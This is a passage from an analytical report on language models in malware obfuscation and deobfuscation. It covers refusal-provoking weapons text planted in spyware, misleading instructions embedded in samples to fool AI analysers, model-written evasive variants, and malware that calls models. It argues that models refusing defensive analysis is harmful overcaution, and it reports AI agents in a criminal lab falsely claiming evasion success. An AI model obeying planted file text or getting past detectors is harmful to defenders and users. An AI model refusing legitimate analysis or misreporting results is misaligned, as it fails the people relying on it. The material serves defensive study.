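Fetterman's argument shows that defenders have a chance to catch the text. Whether they do depends on where they look and how well their filters handle new wording.

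### Text that provokes a refusal

By mid-2026, some malware authors were trying to make the model stop reading a file instead of getting it to call the file harmless. In June, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to spyware whose developer had added text about nuclear and biological weapons. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests on these subjects, so a model that reads such text at the top of a file may refuse the task before it reaches the malicious code.

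The details come from *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* by Socket, a company that monitors software packages. Socket found the malware in PyPI, the main public library of Python code. By then the wider campaign had affected 471 package releases on PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. The malware steals passwords, access keys and other credentials from software developers. The forbidden text is in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, and a heavily obfuscated script follows.

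Socket says that pattern-matching rules, string extraction, deobfuscation and behavioural detection all still work on files that use the trick. The systems at risk are those that consult a language model first and give it the start of a file without marking the contents as untrusted. Socket doesn't report how often the trick caused a refusal.

Some defenders reacted quickly. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026), attackers published six of the malicious packages within a minute on 8 June, and the company quarantined all six within half an hour. One clue, which no comment inside the file could have hidden, was that the attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool. Developers don't normally do that. However, Endor Labs is describing its own product, and one quick response doesn't show how other scanners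 performed.

The technique soon appeared in an attack by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the group's script, which was designed to download another piece of malware and included a decoy request on a forbidden weapons topic. ESET takes the decoy as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The report doesn't establish that the target had one, or that the decoy worked.

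These cases show a flaw in applying ordinary safety refusals to defensive tools. Refusals are meant to stop a model from helping a dangerous user, but here the user is a defender who wants to know what a file does, and the attacker introduced the forbidden subject. The model can describe the malicious code without giving anyone information about weapons, so refusing the whole task prevents no harm and may help the attacker.

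Defenders met refusals even without such bait. In Chen and colleagues' JavaScript tests, GPT-4o refused many requests to deobfuscate malware. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden that increasingly restrictive models place on security teams responding to an attack.

The damage from a refusal depends on how the software handles it. If the software treats a missing answer as a clean result, the malware gets through. If it sends the file to another tool or a person, the attacker gains only a delay and uses up some of the defender's time. That lost time can still be significant. In the earlier invented example, failures on about one sample in ten were enough to wipe out the defenders' gain. Adding a comment that provokes refusals takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

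Defenders can easily counter this version of the trick by removing the comments from a copy of the script before giving it to the model, and keeping the original for separate examination. This doesn't change how the script works. Compiling a program also removes its comments, but the program can still contain text strings, as Skynet did. Model developers could also relax refusals for verified analysts, if they can work out whom to trust.

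### File contents as evidence

Fetterman's general defence is to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Human analysts do this naturally. If a suspicious program contains a note saying it is harmless, they become more suspicious.

Language models don't reliably ignore instructions that attackers hide in malware. ESET attributes the problem to the models' design, because they process trusted instructions and untrusted content without a dependable boundary between them. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the file may help, but the attacker's text may override that warning, so the software around the model has to enforce the separation too.

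The software should label the file's contents as untrusted, keep them apart from the analyst's question, and limit the damage a misled model can do. Check Point Research was worried about systems in which a model both makes the final decision on whether a file is malicious and can run commands on the analyst's computer. A model without those powers can still give a wrong answer, but it can't release the file or run a harmful command. Refusals and missing answers should trigger another check.

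Requiring a model to cite evidence from the code offers further protection. FRUITSHELL's comment, for example, describes a calculation that the script doesn't contain, so the model would have no lines to cite. Project Ire's record of evidence and Bukhteyev's rule about quoting the program both work this way. They are less useful when a model overlooks something, because there is no false claim to check.

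The embedded text can even help defenders. FRUITSHELL's comment did nothing when the script ran, but Talos searched for a phrase from it and found nine more malicious scripts.

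## Does a model that undoes obfuscation also make it cheaper to write?

Malware authors who plant text for an analysing model treat the model as an obstacle, but they can also use it themselves, because AI companies sell the public many of the same models that defenders use. If models were always as good at producing obfuscation as at undoing it, attackers' savings might cancel out some or all of the defenders'.

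### Why the two abilities might come together

Applying a transformation takes much the same knowledge as undoing it. To restore the flattened version of `sum_to`, a model has to identify `s` as the variable that records which piece of code runs next. A model that can do this can probably flatten another function too. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) describes such rewriting as dual-use. Attackers can use it to produce variants that evade a detector, and defenders can use it to produce training examples for one.

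A good deobfuscator also lets malware authors test their obfuscation before using it. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, warn that attackers can simulate any defence that relies on a model if they have the same model. Such testing would help attackers even if the model were very bad at writing obfuscated code, because they could obfuscate the malware with an ordinary tool and use the model only to check the result.

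Malware authors could already test their files against antivirus engines, but those tests show only whether a file is detected. A language model's output also shows how much of the program the model deciphered.

### Why the uplift might still be small

A model gives attackers uplift only if it lets them do more than existing tools allow, and those tools already made obfuscation easy. According to Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, a 2024 study by the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers often use obfuscator.io, a free JavaScript tool with more than 180,000 downloads a week. Tigress does a similar job for C programs. Undoing obfuscation was always the harder task. A model equally good at both tasks could therefore save defenders hours of expert work, while saving attackers a step that already took almost no effort.

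Free obfuscation tools change code in predictable ways, so defenders can recognise their output. A language model might fix this weakness. Unit 42 compared scripts rewritten by a language model with scripts from obfuscator.io and found that the model's versions looked much more like ordinary code. In Collberg's terms, the model may add more stealth than resilience.

The obfuscated code also has to run. Conventional obfuscators follow fixed rules that are supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, but a language model can break the program without warning. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), Codestral, an open-weight model from 2024, rewrote parts of ten Windows malware programs to produce 618 variants. Of these, 73% triggered fewer antivirus engines on VirusTotal than the original program.

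Many of those variants no longer did the same thing as the original. Among the less-detected variants, the share that kept the original behaviour ranged from 20% for one piece of ransomware to 86% for another. One of the researchers spent 13.67 hours fixing code that would not compile. The less-detected variants took an average of 1.6 minutes each to fix. At that rate, if only one in five works, each working variant takes about eight minutes of skilled labour.

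The gain was usually modest as well. For Dexter, which steals card details from shop tills, the share of engines that flagged it fell from 83% to 72%. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector, but that is the best result from 24 combinations of malware program and rewriting approach. In 15 of the 24, the detector still caught every variant. The researchers also tried two other detectors but could not use them for the comparison because they missed all ten original programs.

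Broken code was a much smaller obstacle by 2026. Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a small program that steals files, and they kept the program inside a closed test environment. When they didn't ask for variety, 79 of 100 versions needed no extra attempts, and the average cost was 41 cents per working version. When they asked the model to make each version different from the earlier ones, 63 of 100 needed no extra attempts and the cost rose to 73 cents.

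The variants differed widely in structure, but a single signature could match every complete program in a group of 100. In the earlier cost formula, the attacker produced 100 variants and the defender needed only one analysis to cover them. This result probably overstates the defenders' advantage, because the researchers looked for the signature after they had all the variants and did not report testing it on harmless programs. They also acknowledge that the shared feature came from how they had organised the task, so other malware may not have one.

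Hortea and colleagues conclude that attackers still need a leading commercial model, because the seven small models they ran on their own computers did badly. Five never produced a working program, and the best succeeded in 5.1% of attempts. But the largest had 1.5 billion parameters, so the test shows little about what attackers can do with the larger models that anyone can download. Codestral, for example, has about 15 times as many parameters, and *LLMalMorph* ran it on a single graphics card.

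### Different code, same behaviour

Hiding code from a reader does not hide what the program does when it runs. Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, tested this with an AI coding tool. They asked it for a simple script that archives a folder and sends it to a server, which was on the same computer. They then had it write six variants, each of which got past the signatures for the earlier versions. A monitoring tool recorded the same three actions in all seven scripts: reading the folder, archiving it and opening a network connection.

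The static half of this test was easy for the attacker because the AI tool had also written the signatures, which Roedig and colleagues say a person would probably have made more general. In the behavioural half, the alarm rules made detection easy by naming the exact folder and server that the script used. Backup software in an ordinary company also reads folders and sends them to a server, so broader rules could flag it too. The monitoring program raised a separate warning for each event, so something else had to connect the file access with the network traffic.

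None of the variants tried to disguise its behaviour, for example by waiting between steps. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that rewriting a program's code doesn't by itself change its behaviour. A defender still has to recognise that behaviour as malicious.

### Elastic's password puzzle

The experiments so far tested mainly how well models write obfuscated code. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs spent a week testing Claude Opus 4.6 at both writing and undoing obfuscation, using the same harmless program. The program prompts for a password and displays whether it is correct. The model had to find the password without running the program, by working out how the program scrambled it and reversing the process.

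The researchers used Tigress to protect the program with different transformations and combinations of them. Including an unprotected control, they had 22 targets. Two runs hung for technical reasons, so only 20 targets have a score.

| Protection | Solved | Cost of a success | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 | – |
| One transformation | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to $6.00 | about $6 |
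| Two transformations | 3 of 6 | $1.08 to $3.85 | about $3 to $5 |
| Heavy combinations | 0 of 7 | – | about $2 to $6 |

Opus 4.6 solved 8 of the 20, including 67% of those with a single transformation and 50% of those with a pair. The article's text gives 50% for single transformations and 38.5% for pairs, but these are shares of the eight successes, not success rates, and the second should be 37.5%.

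Going by the individual results, a failed attempt cost at least $4.40 on average, compared with about $2 for a successful one. All 20 attempts cost at least $69, or nearly $9 for each password the model recovered. That is still cheap compared with an expert's time, but a defender would also have to pay an expert to deal with the 12 failures.

The failures partly reflect a limited budget. A second copy of the model, which supervised the work, stopped ten of the twelve unsuccessful attempts because they seemed to be making no progress. On a program with two layers of virtualisation, Opus 4.6 worked out much of the outer layer but used up most of its budget doing so. Elastic Security Labs thinks the model might have finished with more money and a little guidance. An analyst with one important sample could provide both, as Check Point's researchers did with XLoader, but an automated system that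 handles thousands of files could not.

The researchers then took six of the protected versions that Opus 4.6 had solved and switched Tigress to its most aggressive settings. The model solved all six again. The largest increase in cost was from $1.47 to $6.60, a factor of 4.5, and the time for that target rose from 8 minutes to 35. Most of the others changed much less in cost, and one became cheaper. Small differences mean little, because the cost of the unchanged, unprotected control also fell, from 43 cents to 36.

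A defender can easily afford $6.60 for one file. At VirusTotal's former rate of 680,000 new samples a day, that would come to about $4.5 million a day, whereas the person protecting the program only had to change some settings. Elastic Security Labs therefore argues that obfuscation still works against automated analysis, even when the model can undo it.

The article says that language models have shifted the old imbalance "in favor of the attacker". In software protection, the attacker is the person trying to undo the obfuscation, so for malware the shift favours the defender.

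### New disguises written with the same model

The same researchers then used Opus 4.6 to write obfuscation that would defeat Opus 4.6. They developed three ways to obfuscate the password puzzle and revised each until the model could no longer recover the password at an acceptable cost.

| | An early version | The final version |
|---|---|---|
| First disguise | Not solved, $1.50 | Not solved, $9.67 |
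| Second disguise | Solved | Not solved, $5.20 |
| Third disguise | Solved, $2.56 | Not solved, $8.83 |

The model identified how the first disguise worked but reached the project's limit of $10 per program before it finished the decoding. It recognised much of the third disguise's structure but gave the scrambled form of the password as its answer instead of the password itself.

The second disguise would worry a defender most. The $5.20 attempt failed even though the researchers had told the model that the program contained a hidden puzzle. Without this hint, the model soon accepted an innocent explanation of the program and stopped analysing it. An attempt that runs out of money at least shows that the file needs more work, but a quick, confident report that the program is harmless gives the defender no reason to send the file to an expert.

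Telling the model what to conclude worked less well. The researchers planted misleading instructions in some test programs, and none fooled Opus 4.6. Talos had more success with planted text in its own tests.

Elastic Security Labs describes the results as close to those of the hardest Tigress transformations, so by this measure the model added little to what an attacker could already do. Tigress is an existing tool that needs no AI, and heavy combinations of its transformations had already defeated the model seven times out of seven.

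A new disguise has another advantage, though, because defenders haven't seen it before. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that AI agents depend on patterns from their training, so unfamiliar obfuscation disrupts them. That view was reasonable in April 2026, but it looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has succeeded on the mostly unpublished protections in SRE-Bench.

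The money and time needed to create the disguises are also uncertain. The article says that any motivated operator could do it in a long weekend, but it doesn't say how much the model cost in total or how many hours people spent. The researchers were professional malware analysts who knew exactly which model they had to defeat, and a criminal might have neither advantage. But a malware author would need to create each disguise only once and could then reuse it on many programs, at least until defenders learned to recognise it.

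### How far the Elastic result reaches

The experiment used one small puzzle and one model, and the published results list only one attempt for most of the targets. Recovering a password is also harder than much of what defenders need to do. A heavily protected program may look suspicious before anyone understands it, and malware, unlike a password puzzle, eventually has to do something harmful.

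The biggest limitation is that Opus 4.6 had only static tools, which examine a program without running it. The program with the first disguise unpacks itself in about 55 milliseconds when run, whereas the model spent 56 minutes trying to unpack it. Elastic Security Labs calls this a short-term advantage, because agents are gaining the ability to run the programs they examine.

The second disguise didn't impress the researchers either. They were sure that a skilled human could see through it in under five minutes, even with only static tools. A defender could therefore benefit from having a person check a sample of the files that a model has cleared. The experiment doesn't show how large that sample would need to be.

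Newer models are much better at reverse engineering than Opus 4.6, and they may also be better at writing obfuscation. The Elastic experiment used a single model both to write obfuscation and to undo it, so it can't show which ability is improving faster.

### Earlier tests of models as obfuscators

Researchers had already studied whether models can write obfuscated code. *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetamorphASM, a benchmark containing 328,200 obfuscated samples of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. The researchers made each sample by applying one of three simple transformations to a snippet of about 20 instructions.

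The researchers asked language models to apply the same transformations, and three malware experts ranked the output of eight models on 200 snippets. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 ranked highest. The paper concludes that the GPT models did best, although the experts preferred DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on two of the three transformations.

The benchmark can't show whether this would help a malware author. Mohseni and colleagues relied mainly on statistical measures of how far the text had changed, because checking that so many rewritten snippets still worked was impractical. They didn't test the output against any malware detector. All the reference samples also came from ordinary scripts, so the models were imitating what a conventional program already did with little effort.

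A better test of uplift compares a language model with an existing tool. *Next-Gen metamorphism* (Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini with MetaMe, a conventional program that automatically rewrites other programs. The language models produced more varied code and were better at evading YARA rules, a common format for malware signatures. Rewritten versions of Alina, real malware that steals payment card data, also evaded the rules and kept their malicious functions.

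Coppolino and colleagues conclude that producing sophisticated variants now takes much less expertise and effort than detecting them. Their results are good evidence that language models can evade signatures better than an older tool. The broader claim needs more support, because signatures are only one way to detect malware, and changes to the code affect them most directly. A fair comparison of effort would also count the variants that sandboxes and EDR software catch.

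Unit 42 tested a different kind of detector, its own deep-learning model, which classifies scripts without running them. The researchers used a language model to rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript samples that the detector had flagged. The detector then classified 88% of the rewritten samples as harmless, although a separate tool had confirmed that their behaviour was unchanged.

In one example, 13 security vendors on VirusTotal had flagged the original script. None flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. This suggests a disguise that works on one detector may also work on others, though a single example can't show how often. The researchers could also see the exact score their detector gave each script, which a criminal usually can't see for a commercial product.

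### Does retraining restore detection?

Defenders can use the rewritten samples too. Unit 42 took phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, produced 10,000 rewritten versions and added them to the detector's training data. The retrained detector caught 10% more of the real malicious scripts from 2022 and later. Unit 42 suggests the extra training made the detector less sensitive to superficial changes in code.

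This result is useful because it comes from malware that criminals had written and the detector had not seen. But the study doesn't report how often the retrained detector caught the rewritten scripts, so the 88% might have fallen to almost nothing or hardly changed. It also doesn't report what happened when the model rewrote more scripts to get past the new detector.

Even a good score on rewritten samples could be misleading. *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes another way to generate training data for malware detectors, notes that existing evaluations use the same attack strategies to produce both training and test samples. A detector may then learn to recognise one rewriting method and do badly on others.

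If retraining does carry over to unfamiliar rewriting, a single round could cover thousands of variants, including ones that attackers haven't made yet, and the defender wouldn't have to analyse each of them. Otherwise, attackers can change their method and the defender has to train again.

### Reading the defenders' own software

Deobfuscation can also help attackers directly, because makers of security products hide how their software works, for example by encrypting its detection rules or storing them in private formats. An attacker who understands those rules knows what the product is likely to miss.

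*The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company TrustedSec used language models to study five commercial products that protect individual computers. Work that had taken skilled reverse engineers weeks now took days. The models did most of the mapping and summarising and compared versions of a product, while a person checked their conclusions. The same approach worked on different vendors' products with only small changes.

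The article doesn't name the products, give detailed timings, or report how much the findings improved anyone's chances of avoiding detection. Skilled attackers could do this kind of work before language models existed, but the models make it faster and reduce the specialised knowledge it requires.

This weakens the argument that obfuscation matters little because defenders can watch behaviour instead. A program's behaviour remains visible when its code changes, but security software reacts only to behaviour its rules flag as suspicious. An attacker who has read those rules can choose actions that don't trigger them. Elze therefore warns that the lack of an alert doesn't prove that nothing happened.

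Vendors can examine their own products with the same models, and they also have the source code and test systems. Elze accepts this but argues that attackers will still move faster, because an attacker can use a finding within days, while a vendor needs weeks or months to test a fix and release it gradually. That estimate may be too pessimistic for simple detection rules, which vendors can often update without changing the product. It is more convincing for weaknesses in the product's design.

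Defenders now have good reason to assume attackers can read their detection rules, just as Appel assumed that obfuscation algorithms would leak. Elze recommends putting more effort into defences that still work when the attacker knows about them, such as monitoring for unusual logins and allowing only approved programs to run.

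## What does AI-written malware found in use show?

Laboratory studies show that models can rewrite malicious code and write new obfuscation, but not whether criminals use them this way or gain anything from it. Security companies have published a growing number of real cases, usually calling them "AI malware", a label that covers four different things.

Some criminals use a model to write malware, and others use one to write the obfuscation. Some malware contacts a model while running to get commands or new code. Other malware contains no AI but uses a name such as ChatGPT to persuade people to install it. One program can fit several of these descriptions, but a fake ChatGPT installer is not by itself evidence about AI obfuscation.

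### Twelve samples out of 405

The largest count comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 files with any connection to AI, including cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their filenames, and searched for them in records from its parent company's security products. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers. The products raised alerts for all 12, and Unit 42 found no sample that required a new detection method.

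Most of the others were researchers' demonstrations, files companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI label. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody can recover the money.

Eight of the 12 files were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe its developers wrote partly with a language model. (Unit 42 counts seven in its text but lists eight, for a total of 12.) The other four came from four different families with looser links to AI. Unit 42 included one because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. The finding about AI-written code therefore rests largely on one ransomware program from January 2025.

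The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe-finding app, found in more than 50 organisations. It had a valid digital signature, so static checks didn't flag it at first. Behavioural analysis flagged it, partly because the file's contents were nearly random, a sign that it was probably packed or encrypted. The obfuscation therefore helped expose the malware, though nothing suggests that a model wrote it.

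Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That may be true of these samples, but the study can't establish it for AI-written malware in general. The data from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before publication, so a file created later would be missing from them even if it spread widely. Unit 42 doesn't give the ages of the 405 files.

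Detecting 12 out of 12 samples is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A product that misses one sample in five would still catch 12 in a row about 7% of the time. If the eight versions of FunkSec count as one case, only five cases remain, and the same product would catch all five about a third of the time.

Unit 42 was also judging its own company's products, and it built the collection from malware that someone had already identified and linked to AI. The collection would therefore miss any program that escaped every detector, or whose author used AI without leaving any sign of it. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that the number of AI-related samples in public collections far exceeded the number reaching victims, at least until the middle of 2025.

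### A criminal laboratory

A criminal project that the security company Sophos discovered in June 2026 is harder to reconcile with Unit 42's reassurance. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how the project used AI to develop malware and test it against EDR software from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The project had produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos linked it to ransomware and data theft. Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the ransomware group is still active and has victims around the world.

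AI sped up the work, but people still directed it. Sophos found that the models mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments, while people reviewed the results and decided on revisions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*, AI helped write the malware but was not part of it.

The test output that Sophos recovered doesn't clearly support the success rate in the project's own records. In those records, the AI agents first reported that most of the modules failed, then, after several rounds of changes, that almost all of them got past the EDR software. Pilling thinks hallucination by the models probably explains part of the difference between the reports and the test output, though Sophos doesn't have enough data to be sure.

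If so, the criminals had the same problem as a defender whose model invents a server address. Lohn argues that attackers need less reliability than defenders, but this depends on attackers being able to discard the variants that fail. An attacker whose model reports failures as successes doesn't know which ones to discard, and may find out only when a victim's security software blocks the attack.

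Even so, the project weakens the argument that AI affects only how malware is written. The criminals used AI to find out which behaviour EDR software would miss, and they could do so privately, as often as they liked. Only a few of their modules had to work. Sophos doesn't report how many did or what the project cost, so we can't calculate a cost per working variant. It also doesn't report how much of any success came from obfuscation rather than other kinds of evasion.

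Sophos noticed the project because one of the criminals' computers had appeared in a customer's account and was setting off alerts. Rapid7, another security company, found a similar operation after an alert from a customer's computer led its analysts to a server that the operator had left exposed. That operator was also using generative AI to test and deliver malware. Both discoveries depended on the criminals' mistakes, so more careful criminals may be running similar projects that nobody has found.

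### Obfuscation written by a model

The best-documented example of apparently AI-written obfuscation is a phishing campaign that Microsoft (2025) blocked in August 2025. The e-mails came from a small business's hacked account and carried an SVG file disguised as a PDF. SVG is an image format that can also contain scripts. Opening the file sent the user to a web page with a CAPTCHA, which probably led to a fake sign-in page, though Microsoft blocked the campaign before observing that step.

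Attackers usually hide phishing code with encryption. In this file, the attacker instead hid the instructions in a long list of business words such as "revenue" and "shares", next to an invisible bar chart. The attacker was aiming for what Collberg calls stealth, since someone glancing at the file might have taken it for a company dashboard.

Microsoft suspected that a model had written the code and asked its own AI assistant, Security Copilot, which agreed. The assistant called the code "not something a human would typically write from scratch". It gave five reasons:

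- long descriptive names with random characters at the end
- an over-engineered structure
- generic comments in formal business language
- thorough but formulaic obfuscation
- technically correct file declarations that the attack didn't need

Microsoft argues that such traits can become new detection signals, so using a model to make code look innocent may make the code easier to recognise. That is plausible, but this campaign was stopped because of other signs. The e-mails were addressed to their sender, with the real recipients hidden. The attachment's name imitated a different file type, and the script led to a domain that Microsoft already associated with phishing. The landing page also tracked visitors in a suspicious way.

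The obfuscation itself was another signal, even though Microsoft had never seen this kind before. Its software could flag the business words as suspicious without decoding them. Microsoft doesn't report how well a detector based on AI style would work. Legitimate programmers use the same models, so a detector that relied on style alone could flag a lot of harmless code. The campaign was also small, and one blocked campaign is not enough to tell how many others got through.

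State-linked attackers have used simpler AI-written obfuscation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of irrelevant code, apparently written by a language model, that makes the malicious part harder to find. LONGSTREAM is used to download other malware, but it contains 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

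CANFAIL contains even clearer signs of AI authorship. Comments in its source code label the unused blocks, which helps analysts see what they can ignore. Presumably, the malware's author asked a model for filler and kept the model's explanations.

Adding filler code is one of the oldest techniques in the 1997 taxonomy, and existing tools that trace which statements affect a result can remove much of it. The filler could still fool a quick check or increase the cost of having a model read all the code. Google doesn't report whether it delayed detection or analysis in either case. These two families show that attackers use AI-written obfuscation in operations, but not that it works better than the free tools they already had.

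### Malware that asks a model for new code

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was meant to have a model obfuscate it again after it had infected a computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a script that prompts Gemini, Google's own model, for code that antivirus software won't recognise. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. The polymorphic engines of the early 1990s also changed malware's code to avoid detection, but they followed fixed rules that defenders could study.

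The malware was still an experiment. In one version, the author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new. Google saw no sign that the malware could compromise a victim's device or network. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google discovered it by searching VirusTotal uploads for programs that contacted Gemini. The malware's author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see whether antivirus engines detected them.

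The design also has weaknesses that better obfuscation wouldn't remove. The malware has to contact an AI service, which defenders can watch for, and it needs an access key, which the service can cancel. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX. Each rewritten version also had to carry the same key, decoy program and instructions for the next rewrite. A signature might match those shared parts, however different the rest looked.

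There is also no one on the infected computer to repair a bad rewrite. If each hourly rewrite had a 1% chance of breaking the script, about a fifth of the copies would stop working within a day and about four-fifths within a week. The 1% is invented, but even the much newer model that Hortea and colleagues tested didn't always produce a working program at the first attempt.

Other malware that calls a model mostly wants something else from it.

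| Malware | What it asks a model for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A disguised version of its own code | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts that steal and encrypt files | University prototype |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect documents and system details | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more secrets on the infected computer | Used in operations |

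The only program in this group that queries a language model for obfuscation is an experiment. The two that attackers have used in operations query one for help with stealing information. PROMPTSTEAL belongs to APT28, a Russian state group, and was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

Malware can still hide code from an analyst by getting it from a model. PROMPTSTEAL's file doesn't contain the commands it will run, so no deobfuscator can recover them from the file. But the file does contain the malware's requests to the model, and Google could tell from these what information it was designed to collect. A plain-language request may be easier to understand than the code it replaces.

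HONESTCUE leaves less code for analysts to recover. It runs the code it receives from Gemini directly in memory without saving it to disk, probably to frustrate static analysis, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. An analyst could run the malware and record Gemini's reply, but only while the service still accepted the malware's key. Google also notes that the request looks harmless out of context, which makes it hard for the service to refuse.

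Newer malware may depend less on any single AI provider. CLOSEDQUORUM, which researchers reported in September 2026, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini to decide its next action and can keep running if it loses one of them, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). This makes it harder to shut down by cancelling an API key, but its traffic to four AI services gives defenders more to look for.

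### Code written for a single attack

An attacker can also avoid signatures without obfuscating anything. Huntress, a company that monitors customers' networks, describes an intrusion in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. On 3 June 2026, someone used stolen credentials to enter a company's network and ran a script that listed its users and computers. The script was messy and noisy, and nothing in it hid what it did. Huntress is certain that a model wrote it.

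The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code ran. The script tried five ways to find the network's main server, one of which still contained a placeholder name. It also produced a neatly formatted web page summarising the stolen information, which Huntress suspects the model added without being asked.

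Nobody had seen this exact script before, so its hash could not have been on any list of known malware. Earlier intruders often used well-known tools for this job, and one signature for such a tool could protect thousands of companies. A script written for one attack won't be used again, so a signature written afterwards doesn't protect anyone, however easily a model can read the script.

Behavioural detection loses much less. An intruder who wants a list of a company's computers has to request it from the network, and there are far fewer ways to do that than to write the script. Roedig and colleagues' laboratory scripts showed the same pattern. In the Huntress case, Windows had logged the script's text as it ran, and analysts rebuilt the whole program from those logs.

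But defenders can see malicious behaviour and still fail to stop it in time. Administrators also list users and computers, so an alert for every such request would be useless. About half an hour after running the script, the intruder started a file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data, and seems to have copied files from the server before searching for more. Huntress doesn't say when it first raised an alarm.

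The intruder then used a familiar ready-made tool, so AI had not replaced the usual methods. Huntress describes the attack as an old routine made faster with some help from AI.

Deobfuscation was almost no help here, since anyone who knows the language can read the script. If writing new code becomes easy enough, some attackers may no longer disguise old code just to avoid signatures. They would still have other reasons to obfuscate, but a shift towards readable, disposable scripts would reduce both what attackers gain from AI obfuscation and what defenders gain from undoing it.

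Attackers who use AI agents could make such code more common. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes Google research on a 2026 attack in which agents helped break into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, in under six hours. A signature released the next morning would have come too late. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting a growing shift from simple prompting to autonomous groups of agents.

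### Can anyone prove that a model wrote it?

All of these findings depend on recognising AI-written code, and the evidence is often circumstantial. For example, Unit 42 thinks FunkSec's pace suggests AI help, because its developers compiled seven versions in six days. That pace is weak evidence unless we know how much new code each version contained. Programmers routinely compile several versions of a program in a day, and automatic tools could generate large numbers of variants long before language models existed.

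Style is somewhat better evidence. Lindsay Kaye, the threat-intelligence chief whom Zorz interviewed in November 2026, looks for uniform comments on every function, well-written log messages and emojis. Malware authors rarely document their work so carefully. But Kaye points out that placeholder names appeared in malware before AI, because authors copied example code from the internet. The made-up server name in the Huntress script would be weak evidence by itself, but together with the title and the odd design it makes a strong case that AI wrote it.

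These clues are easiest to find in readable scripts, since compilation removes comments. Obfuscation makes it harder to judge whether AI wrote the code, and Kaye says it isn't easy to tell whether a custom technique came from the malware's author or from a model. The AI-written obfuscation that researchers have identified is therefore likely to be careless work, such as CANFAIL, which still contained explanatory comments. Studies of AI malware might miss attackers who deleted the comments and renamed the variables.

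False positives are also possible. Microsoft relied on Security Copilot, itself an AI system, to judge whether AI had written the phishing code, and didn't report the tool's error rate on such questions. One of the tool's five clues, random characters in names, is also common in the output of ordinary obfuscators.

A program's purpose may be unclear even when its use of AI is obvious. ESET at first took PROMPTLOCK for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, but NYU researchers had built it as a prototype. Counting it as criminal malware would have overstated the threat, though estimates can also be too low when they miss a careful criminal's use of AI.

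John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If that is even roughly right, defenders will soon learn very little from separating AI-written malware from the rest. The backlog of unanalysed malware would be a more useful sign of which side is gaining, because defenders can measure it without knowing who or what wrote the code.

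## Can developers offer deobfuscation and withhold obfuscation?

Several of the malware authors in these cases relied on commercial AI services, so the companies that run those services have some control over what attackers can do. In principle, a developer could let its models remove obfuscation but not write it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted roughly this policy in 2026, and OpenAI adopted a similar one. Both companies consider what a user asks for and, for riskier work, who the user is.

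### How Anthropic sorts requests

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic trains these classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity work.

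| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
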